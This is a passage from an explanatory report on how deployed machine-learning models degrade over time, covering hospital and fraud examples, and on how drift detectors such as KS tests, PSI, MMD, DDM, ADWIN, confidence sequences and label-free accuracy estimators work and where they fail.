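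### Hospital models over nine years

The mean squared error combines ranking errors with calibration errors, which need different repairs. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) measured the two separately. The researchers used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven maintained their discrimination (how well they ranked patients by risk), but their calibration declined as they increasingly overestimated the risk. For example, if the true odds of injury halved at every score, the odds correction would raise the threshold on the old score from 0.10 to about 0.18, although the AUC would be unchanged.

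A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), used seven methods to predict deaths within 30 days, starting from 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, reports that discrimination held and calibration deteriorated for every method. Calibration declined less for random forests and neural networks than for the regression models.

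Other studies disagree about which type of model holds up best over time. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression was steadier than more complex models. It kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Because the results conflict, an operator can't rely on the type of model alone to prevent calibration drift.

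### Heart surgery in the United Kingdom

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied 227,087 heart operations; 2.76% of the patients died in hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested them and EuroSCORE II, an established risk score, on operations from January 2017 to March 2019.

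Their main measure combines five others. Two are the AUC and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. A third is net benefit, which adds correct decisions and subtracts wrong ones, using the relative harm of each kind of error that a threshold implies. The other two fall as the scores become less accurate as probabilities. The combined measure fell for every model between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019.

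The table shows this drop for the four best models. The other two columns are estimates that extend the study's monthly trends over 26 months.

| Model | Fall in combined measure | Fall in AUC | Fall in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0244 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.0288 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0205 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Neural network | 0.0272 | 0.036 | 0.0038 |

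XGBoost declined most on the combined measure but still scored highest at the end, while the neural network lost the most AUC. Logistic regression showed no significant decline in calibration, and the random forest showed none in net benefit. The models' ranking of cases worsened even where calibration held, the opposite of what happened in the veterans' hospitals.

The study reports p-values below 0.0001 for these falls, which overstates how certain they are. The tests that compare the two quarters appear to use 1,000 random resamples of the same patients, and drawing more resamples lowers the p-value without adding evidence. XGBoost's combined measure had a standard deviation of 0.005 across resamples of the whole test period. A single quarter contains about a ninth of the patients, so the standard deviation should be about three times as large (0.015) for one quarter and about 0.021 for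 the difference between two quarters. On this rough estimate, the 95% interval for XGBoost's change runs from a gain of 0.013 to a loss of 0.070. The other models' declines add little evidence, because all the models scored the same patients.

Even if the declines are real, they may not matter to patients. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews*, a reviewer called them relatively small and asked what they would mean in practice. Dong and colleagues replied that even small changes can affect patients, and they extended the trends to January 2030. On that projection, XGBoost's net benefit would fall from 0.905 to 0.896, which they considered clinically insignificant, and the neural network's would fall from 0.904 to 0.881, which they considered significant.

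They gave no cut-off for this judgement and wrote that acceptable limits still have to be agreed. They also projected almost 11 years ahead from only 27 months of data. Their net benefit is an average over all thresholds, including many that no surgeon would use, so it can't show whether decisions at any one threshold became worse.

### Photographs, headlines and satellite images

Outside medicine, studies of change over time have often measured only accuracy. For *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected six tasks from different fields. They trained models for each task on earlier data, then compared the models' results on held-out cases from the same period with those on later cases.

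| Task | Same period | Later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in US yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Subject of a news article, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

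The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for deaths in hospital, which are the AUC multiplied by 100. All are for models trained in the standard way, without any method for coping with change. The average drop is 11.5 points, about 15% of the starting values, although the paper's abstract gives 20%.

The periods in the table differ, so it doesn't show which field changes fastest. The satellite models lost 4 points on images from the two years after training, whereas the yearbook models were trained on photographs taken before 1970 and tested on photographs from several later decades, as fashions changed. The yearbook models also did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so performance does not always get worse as a model ages.

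The result for deaths in hospital is the hardest to interpret. The later AUC had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs that differed only in their random seed, so a hospital using the same data and method might have seen either a severe or a mild decline. The inputs were codes for diagnoses and treatments, and US hospitals adopted a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, during the test period. Part of the drop may therefore come from the coding system, as it did after the record system changed in Boston.

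These results can't show how common degradation is, because Yao and colleagues selected tasks in which performance dropped substantially. They rejected a rainfall task because it showed no clear drop. Models trained only on earlier months were right in 46.1% of later cases, compared with 47.6% for models trained on a mixture of all months. They also rejected a task on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because the drop, though large, was sudden, and they wanted gradual change.

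### Does the mix of cases change, or the risk?

Yao and colleagues do not separate changes in the mix of cases from changes in the risk for cases with the same inputs. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attempts this for tabular data (records with named columns such as age and occupation). The method gives most weight to the kinds of cases that are common in both the old and new data. If a model does worse on those cases in the new data, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed. The rest of the drop in performance comes from the different mix of cases.

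In one study, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of datasets. A change in P(y | x) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of them, though the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%. The researchers suspect that missing inputs are responsible. For example, two people with the same age and education may earn different amounts because of local economic conditions that aren't in the records.

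Most of these comparisons were between places, so they don't establish that concept drift is also the main reason models degrade over time. When an income model was moved from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept drift accounted for 89% of the fall. When a taxi model was moved from New York to Bogotá, concept drift accounted for the whole fall of 16.1 points. The only comparison over time among the paper's main examples used a public health insurance model trained on 2010 data and tested on 2017 data. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept drift accounted for only 13% of that, but one comparison can't establish what usually happens over time.

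### Models that held up

The clearest evidence of stability comes from the veterans' hospitals, where seven models kept their discrimination for nine years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals and found no significant variation in AUC over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not make the models less useful for decisions, as measured by net benefit. This can happen when the calibration errors are far from the decision threshold.

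However, the study describes its sepsis and delirium datasets as small, and finding no significant change in a small dataset is weak evidence of stability. Suppose a hospital records 50 events and 950 other cases a year, and its model has an AUC of 0.80. Sampling error alone gives that AUC a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. If the hospital compared two such years, a fall of less than about 0.10 would not be statistically significant. With 40 times as many cases in each year, the smallest significant fall would be about 0.02. Hospitals should therefore report how large a fall their data can rule out.

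### What tends to fail first

In hospital records, calibration usually fails before discrimination, partly because label shift makes the scores wrong without changing their order. Kopanitsa's newer study of live systems also found that calibration generally failed first. The heart-surgery models are a partial exception.

Moving a model to a new place can have a similar effect. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere. But its calibration slope was only 0.304, and it predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred.

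It is less clear whether calibration fails first in other fields, because Vela, Yao, Liu and their colleagues report overall errors, accuracy or the AUC and do not track calibration. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall because the model ranks cases less well or because the threshold no longer suits the scores.

The speed of degradation varies at least as much as the order. Some weather models stayed accurate for years, the satellite models lost 4 points within two years, and the change of record system in Boston damaged the ranking almost immediately. Operators can't infer from any of these studies how long a threshold will stay safe, so they have to measure performance on their own system's recent cases.

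## How drift detectors work

Measuring performance on recent cases requires the true outcomes, called labels, which may arrive weeks after the decision. Operators therefore also use drift detectors, procedures that compare recent inputs, scores or errors with a reference and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. The same data can produce very different alarms depending on the choice of what to compare, which reference to use and where to set the limit.

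### What teams monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies selected from 9,147 results in six databases, comprising 100 formal publications and 36 other sources, such as preprints, blogs and tool documentation. The studies most often monitored model performance, data drift and anomalies (single unusual inputs), and nearly half described monitoring that needs no labels. To detect data drift, 19 studies used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, nine used a stability index and one used a kernel test, all of which compare two samples. The review left out papers that only present a new detection method, so it is a better guide to monitoring practice than to research on detectors.

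For their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues accepted only sources with evidence of practical use, and they also included systems built on language models. These sources most often monitored operational signals (such as response times and failed requests), changes in inputs, safety, and changes in scores. Only two monitored concept drift, although it had ranked second among the aspects of model behaviour in the 2025 review. The stricter selection and the 38 sources that dealt only with generative AI may each explain part of the difference. No source covered a whole system, from data preparation to the effect on the business. Since 39 of the 94 sources were tool websites, the counts may reflect what vendors offer more than what operators use.

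Operational signals reveal when a system stops working or slows down, as when Cloudflare's software crashed on an oversized file. They are of little use when the system promptly returns a plausible but wrong score, as Equifax's server did for three weeks. An operator has to examine the numbers themselves to find such a fault.

### Comparing one input in two samples

Suppose a bank wants to know whether payment amounts have changed since its fraud model went live. It compares a reference sample from the month before launch with a sample of today's payments:

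| Amount | Reference share | Today's share | Reference, running total | Today, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $20 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 0.05 |
| $20 to $50 | 20% | 18% | 40% | 33% | 0.07 |
| $50 to $100 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 53% | 0.07 |
| $100 to $200 | 20% | 22% | 80% | 75% | 0.05 |
| Over $200 | 20% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the running totals, 0.07 in this table. The full test checks every amount instead of just the edges of the bands, so it could find a slightly larger gap. In symbols, if F_ref(z) is the share of reference payments at or below the amount z, and F_new(z) is the same share today, the statistic is

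D = the maximum over all z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

Even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the test raises an alarm only when the gap between them exceeds a limit. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a gap above the limit 5% of the time. For two large samples of n cases each, the limit is about 1.36 × √(2/n). This is 0.086 for samples of 500 payments and 0.061 for samples of 1,000, so a gap of 0.07 raises an alarm only with the larger samples.

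The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring and uses the shares in the bands directly. For each band, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares, then adds up the results:

PSI = sum of (new share − reference share) × ln(new share / reference share).

The lowest band contributes (0.15 − 0.20) × ln(0.15 / 0.20) = 0.014, and the total for all five is about 0.03. Analysts conventionally treat a value below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as large change. On this scale, the payments are stable, whatever the sample size. The index has no finite value if a band is empty in one sample, so software usually replaces the zero with a small number, and the result then depends on that number.

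### Significance is not size

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects smaller changes as the samples grow. With a million payments in each sample, the limit for an alarm falls to about 0.002. The test could then raise an alarm just because the share of payments up to $50 has risen from 40.0% to 40.2%. The change is probably real, but few operators would act on it. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues list excessive sensitivity at production scale among the open problems in drift detection.

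The stability index has the opposite weakness, because its customary limits do not allow for chance variation. With ten equal-sized bands and 100 cases in each sample, two samples from the same distribution give an index of about 0.18 on average. An analyst using the customary limits would call this a moderate change, even though the distribution is the same. With a million cases in each sample, chance adds almost nothing to the index.

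Neither limit is related to the system's decision threshold. In the running example, 650 of 10,000 cases a day score at least 0.10. If this number doubled to 1,300, the stability index with one band on each side of the threshold would be only 0.05, and finer bands would not raise it if the pattern of scores within each side stayed the same. The gap in the running totals would be 0.065, which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 500 cases would usually miss. Counting the alerts would reveal the change at once, since random variation in the daily count has a standard deviation of only about 25. A simple count of cases above the threshold can therefore be more informative than a general test of the whole distribution.

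### False alarms from many tests

A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed. If a system has 200 unchanged inputs and tests each one daily, it produces 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day on average, or about 730 a year. Suppose a real fault affects one input every 50 days. Even if the tests always catch it, staff will receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. As with the fraud alerts, most of these alarms are false because real faults are rare relative to the number of tests.

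The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If each of the 200 tests runs at 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005, the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 1%. But the correction makes real changes harder to detect. With 500 cases in each sample, the gap needed for an alarm rises from about 0.10 to about 0.15.

### Several inputs at once

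Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all payments are large and half come from far away. Last month, the large payments came from nearby and the small ones from far away, but now it is the other way round. The distributions of amounts and distances are the same as before, so a separate test of each would miss the change.

A kernel test compares whole cases. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The usual statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

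MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical payments, 0.5 for payments that differ in one respect and 0.25 for those that differ in both. Within each month, half of all pairs are identical and half differ in both respects, so the average similarity is 0.625. Every payment from last month differs from every payment from this month in exactly one respect, so the average similarity between the months is 0.5. The statistic is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. If nothing had changed, the average between the months would also have been 0.625 and the statistic would have been 0.

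To set a limit, the software combines the two samples, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the statistic. It raises an alarm at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value at least as high as the original split. The number of comparisons grows quickly with sample size. Two samples of 1,000 cases contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million.

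*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early comparison of such methods on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. The researchers added noise to the images, rotated them or removed some from one class, then checked whether each method detected the change. Since an image contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of the methods first reduced it to a few. One way was to run the images through the existing classifier and test its ten output scores separately, with a Bonferroni correction. Another was to train a new model, a domain classifier, to distinguish old images from new ones. If it did better than guessing, the images had changed.

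The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected at the 5% level. The kernel column shows results for the version of that method that did best overall.

| New images | Classifier's scores, tested separately | Raw pixels, tested separately | Kernel test | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 61% | 51% |
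| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | Not run | 67% |

The classifier's own scores worked best overall, and most operators already store them. But even with 10,000 images, this method detected only 54% of the small shifts, compared with all of the large ones. Removing images of one class, a form of label shift, was particularly hard to detect. The tests detected it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. These rates depend on which shifts the researchers simulated, so they do not predict how often a detector would succeed in a live system.

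Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on the original digit collection, which its creators had split into training and test images. The detector raised an alarm there too, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference was real but harmless to the classifier. They tested each sample once and left monitoring a continuous stream as an open question.

### Detectors that follow errors

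Where labels arrive reasonably soon, a detector can watch the model's errors instead of its inputs. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and three co-authors proposed in 2004, needs only a running count of mistakes. After i labelled cases, let p be the share that the model got wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that share is

s = √(p × (1 − p) / i).

While the model works as before, p stays roughly level and s shrinks, so p + s tends to fall. DDM records p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

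Suppose a model gets 10% of the first 400 cases wrong and 20% of later cases. To keep the arithmetic short, the table updates the figures only at the cases shown, whereas DDM updates them after every case.

| Labelled cases | Errors so far | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.130 | New minimum |
| 200 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.121 | New minimum |
| 400 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.115 | New minimum |
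| 450 | 50 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 | No alarm |
| 500 | 60 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.135 | Warning |
| 550 | 70 | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.141 | Warning |
| 600 | 80 | 0.133 | 0.014 | 0.147 | Drift |

After 400 cases, the warning level is 0.100 + 2 × 0.015 = 0.130 and the drift level is 0.145. DDM declares drift within 200 cases of the change. If the error rate had doubled after 4,000 cases instead of 400, DDM would have needed about 420 cases to detect it, because p is an average over the whole history and a longer history dilutes recent errors more.

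ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by forgetting old cases. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. For an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁, the basic version of the limit is

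√( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts at each step.

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the window holds 2,000 cases with 10% errors when the error rate rises to 20%. After 500 new cases, the limit is 0.124, so a difference of 0.10 is too small for an alarm. After 1,000 new cases, the limit is 0.096, so ADWIN drops the older cases. ADWIN is slower here than DDM in the example above, partly because the basic formula has to hold for any results between 0 and 1. Versions that account for the observed variation react sooner.

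Both methods usually count a missed event and a false alert as one error each, although one may cost nine times as much as the other. In the running example, the unchanged rule's errors fall from 530 to 508 a day when the base rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, so neither detector would raise an alarm, even though the threshold is now far too low. Weighting the errors by cost would not help here, because the daily cost also falls when there are fewer events to miss.

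### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when an operator checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who checks every morning and acts on the first alarm faces a higher risk, because each check can produce a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks of a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

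Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this problem using streams of 1,000 values with a known average. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should be above the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound roughly met that limit when they calculated it once per stream. When they recalculated it repeatedly as the values arrived, the share of streams in which it was above the true average at least once soon passed 10%.

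DDM has the same weakness. Its thresholds of two and three standard deviations resemble those used for a single test, but it checks after every case and has no guaranteed limit on false alarms over time. ADWIN limits the false alarm rate at each step, but false alarms can still add up over thousands of steps.

A simple fix is to divide the accepted chance of a false alarm among all future checks. For example, the first check can use 61% of it, the second 15% and the third 7%, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The shares never add up to more than 100%, however long the monitoring lasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this is stricter than necessary, because successive checks use mostly the same data. They instead use confidence sequences, bounds that hold at all times simultaneously and are usually tighter.

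### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply these bounds to a model's risk, meaning its average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, for how much the risk may rise before it matters.
2. Use labelled cases from before launch to calculate an upper bound on the original risk.
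3. After launch, update a lower bound on the current risk whenever new labels arrive.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the operator allows a 5% chance of error for each bound, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often the operator checks. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance. The method therefore does not raise an alarm for many harmless shifts that a test on the inputs would flag.

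Suppose the model got 10% of 1,000 cases wrong before launch. In one of the researchers' simulations, 1,000 cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, which would make the upper bound here 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm limit is 17.5%. If the error rate then rises to 16%, the increase exceeds the operator's tolerance, but the method will probably never raise an alarm, because a valid lower bound on the error rate seldom exceeds the true rate. With more labelled cases from before launch, the method would miss fewer such increases.

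The delay depends strongly on how far the error rate rises above the limit. Take a simple lower bound that shares out the 5% among the looks as described above. After t labelled cases, it equals the observed error rate minus

√( ln(π²t² / (6 × 0.05)) / (2t) ).

If the true error rate rises to 30% as soon as the model goes live, the alarm comes after about 510 labelled cases. If it rises only to 20%, the alarm comes after about 18,500 cases. The tighter bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend would shorten both delays, but no method can reliably detect a small rise from a few cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly concludes that its own detector's expected delay grows as the rise in average loss gets smaller.

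The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The loss must have a fixed maximum, which is true when each decision is scored as right or wrong but not when the loss is money lost to fraud, unless the operator caps the amount. The labelled cases must represent the cases the operator wants to monitor, although the labels may arrive late. The cases must also be independent, which is doubtful for card fraud because a single gang can cause hundreds of linked cases in a week. The distribution may change after launch, and some of the bounds remain valid while it keeps drifting.

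With those bounds, however, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of its first 10,000 cases and 20% of those after that. The average reaches the alarm limit of 17.5% only after another 30,000 cases, so a long good record delays detection of new errors, as it does in DDM. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors the average since the start, but aims to shorten the delay while still controlling false alarms.

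As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Recent tests react faster because they contain no old successes. But with endless new tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee applies only to the average wait before one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that wait is at least 1/δ cases, which is only 10 cases for δ = 0.10. A system with 10,000 cases a day that can tolerate one false alarm every 100 days needs a δ of one in a million. In the example above, with the alarm limit still at 17.5%, using this smaller δ would lengthen the delay in detecting a rise to 30% from about 510 cases to about 890.

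### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales apply sequential testing to the data themselves, so they can work without labels. A martingale represents a gambler's capital in a fair game, and here the detector bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The detector scores how unusual each new case is, for example by its distance from the nearest earlier case, and ranks that score among those of all the cases so far. If the cases still come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, with ties broken at random.

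Suppose the detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each new case will be in the stranger half. It multiplies its capital by 1.5 if it is and by 0.5 if not. As long as nothing has changed, both results are equally likely, so the capital stays the same on average. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

If the inputs change so that 80% of new cases fall in the stranger half, the capital grows by about 20% per case and reaches 100 after about 25 cases. In practice, growth would slow as the changed cases join the comparison group and begin to look normal. A long period without drift also delays the alarm. Each win followed by a loss multiplies the capital by 0.75, so after 100 ordinary cases it has typically fallen below one millionth, and the detector would then need about 100 changed cases, instead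 of 25, to raise the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a detector depends heavily on the measure of strangeness and responds to any change, harmful or not. In 2025, Prinster and colleagues proposed WATCH, which addresses part of this objection. It reweights earlier cases to match a mild change in the mix of inputs, like the one at the hospital that took over a nursing home's patients. The capital should then grow mainly when weighting cannot account for the new cases, either because they are unlike any earlier ones or because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. If the estimated weights are wrong, however, the game is no longer exactly fair and the limit on false alarms may not hold.

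### The detector's own fixed settings

A detector's own threshold and reference data can go out of date, like those of the model it monitors. If the bank's payments grow from 500 to 10,000 a day, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level that compares equally large samples will start to flag gaps as small as 0.019, down from 0.086. Staff will then receive alarms about changes that were previously too small to trigger them, even though nobody has changed the setting. A team that retrains its model also needs new reference scores, because the old ones came from a different model.

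The choice of reference affects which changes the detector can find. With a fixed reference from an ordinary month, the bank will get an alarm every holiday season, when overseas payments increase. If the bank compares each day with the day before, it will miss slow changes. Suppose the share of payments over $200 rises by 0.1 percentage points (0.001) a day. This is far below the limit of 0.019 for samples of 10,000 payments, so comparing each day with the day before will almost never reveal the trend. Comparing each day with a fixed reference would probably reveal it within about three weeks.

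In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, software usually ran the tests and sent the alarms, while people chose most of the measures and helped set the limits. Fifteen sources reported trouble with badly set limits or poor alarms, and 19 offered help, including limits that adjust themselves to recent data. Self-adjusting limits save work, but they can hide the change they are meant to detect. If the limit for the daily number of alerts is always 20% above the past month's average, a rise of 5% a month will never trigger an alarm, although the number of alerts will have grown by 80% after a year.

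## What an alarm does not show: harm, cause and missing outcomes

A drift alarm means that recent data differ from the reference data. Before changing anything, the operator also needs to know what caused the difference and whether decisions have become worse. The operator can't answer either question from the inputs alone, and the outcomes that could show whether decisions have become worse may arrive months later or never.

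### Change without harm

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on single inputs can detect a real change that leaves the model's performance intact.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, found such a case in hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly dropped. Their monitor, designed to ignore harmless changes, raised few alarms, while the methods they compared it with raised more. In a live hospital, staff would have spent time checking each extra alarm without finding a fault.

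### Two worlds with the same inputs

The opposite failure, harm without an alarm, is harder to prevent. In an earlier example, fraudsters switched from payments that scored 0.40 to payments that scored 0.05, and the bank's daily cost rose from 850 to 1,600. The number of payments of each type stayed the same, just as it would have at a bank where the fraudsters did not switch.

1. A monitor without new labels can use only the inputs, the scores computed from them and the data from before launch.
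2. All of these are the same at both banks.
3. The monitor therefore behaves in the same way at both. If it uses random sampling, it has the same chance of raising an alarm.
4. At one bank the alarm would be false, and at the other it would be correct.

If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the unchanged bank, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the fraud at the other bank. Collecting more payments doesn't help, because the extra payments also look the same at both banks. A more sensitive limit raises both chances equally.

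Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an operator who perfectly knows the old joint distribution and the new distribution of inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, also determines the new P(y | x), the risk at given inputs.

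Without outcomes, an operator can work out a model's accuracy only by assuming something about those outcomes. Suppose two classifiers differ on only one type of payment, which the first calls legitimate and the second calls fraudulent. If this type makes up a share w of all payments and has a fraud risk of p, the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's is w × (1 − 2p). Anyone who could work out both accuracies could therefore work out p. A method that worked for every classifier would reveal the fraud risk of every type of payment, which is what the model was supposed to predict. Working out the accuracy of one particular model may require less knowledge.

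### One change, two explanations

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, but the two assumptions can give very different estimates. Garg and colleagues use a pair of bell curves to show that a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other, even though the data are identical.

The fraud system is a simpler case. Each day it processes 9,000 domestic payments, 90 of them fraudulent, and 1,000 overseas payments, 110 of them fraudulent. It raises an alert on every overseas payment. Then overseas payments double to 2,000 a day, while the total stays at 10,000. No outcomes are available yet.

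| | Frauds missed (domestic) | Frauds caught (overseas) | False alerts | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 110 | 890 | 1,700 |
| After, if it is covariate shift | 80 | 220 | 1,780 | 2,500 |
| After, if it is label shift | 1,070 | 1,308 | 692 | 10,322 |

Under covariate shift, domestic payments still carry a 1% fraud risk and overseas payments an 11% risk, so the rule is still right. Under label shift, 55% of frauds and 9% of legitimate payments still come from overseas, so the overseas share can reach 20% only if fraud now makes up about 24% of all payments. The fraud risk of a domestic payment then rises to 13%, and the system should raise an alert on domestic payments too.

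A bank would probably reject the second explanation, because so much fraud would bring many complaints, but those complaints are evidence from outside the inputs. With more types of payment, the inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, because label shift requires the new mix of types to be a blend of the old mix among frauds and the old mix among legitimate payments. The inputs can't rule out covariate shift this way, because it is compatible with any mix of familiar types.

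Some methods are explicitly limited to one kind of shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a method that looks for changes without labels but assumes that only the base rate moves. An operator can check whether that assumption is plausible, but the assumptions of other methods are harder to find.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The operator uses labelled data from before launch to find the confidence level where the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on that data. If the classifier gets 10% of these cases wrong, and 10% have a confidence below 0.70, the level is 0.70. If 18% of new cases fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate for those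 new cases is 18%.

The classifier may be right about many of the cases below 0.70 and wrong about some above it. The method only needs the share of cases below 0.70 to still equal the error rate after the shift. It won't if the classifier becomes confidently wrong, as the fraud model did when the risk of low-scoring payments rose.

The researchers tested the method on collections of images and text and compared its estimates with the true accuracy. The table shows the average gap between the two, in percentage points, for one version of the method and for simply using the average confidence as the estimate. Both use recalibrated probabilities.

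| New data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 18.3 | 29.9 |

In the last two rows, the classes were familiar but the subgroups were not, as when a classifier trained to recognise dogs has to classify new breeds. Thresholded confidence was still the better method, but a gap of 18 points is too large for most decisions, because a model with an estimated accuracy of 80% could be right only 62% of the time. Drift is also likely to produce new subgroups, so the method is least accurate in a situation where an operator might well need it.

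Accuracy can also be the wrong target. In the running example of 10,000 cases a day, the alert system makes the right decision in 94.7% of cases, but a system that never raised an alert would be right in 98%. An operator could instead estimate the number of missed events by adding up the scores of all cases without an alert. This works only if the scores are still calibrated on the new data, and the operator can't check that without labels.

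### Models that disagree

Another approach is to check whether several models that fit the old data equally well make different predictions on the new data. If they agree, the old data probably determine the predictions for these cases, but if they don't, the deployed model's predictions may be no better than guesses.

Nguyen and colleagues' monitor, D3M, applies this idea without storing the training data. The network's last layer produces a range of plausible predictions instead of one. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range, records how often each set differs from the model's usual answers, and keeps the highest rate. It first repeats this process on ordinary data to build a reference set of highest rates. After launch, it raises an alarm if the highest rate in a new batch is among the top 10% of the reference values, so about 10% of unchanged batches cause a false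 alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Small photographs, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images, other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

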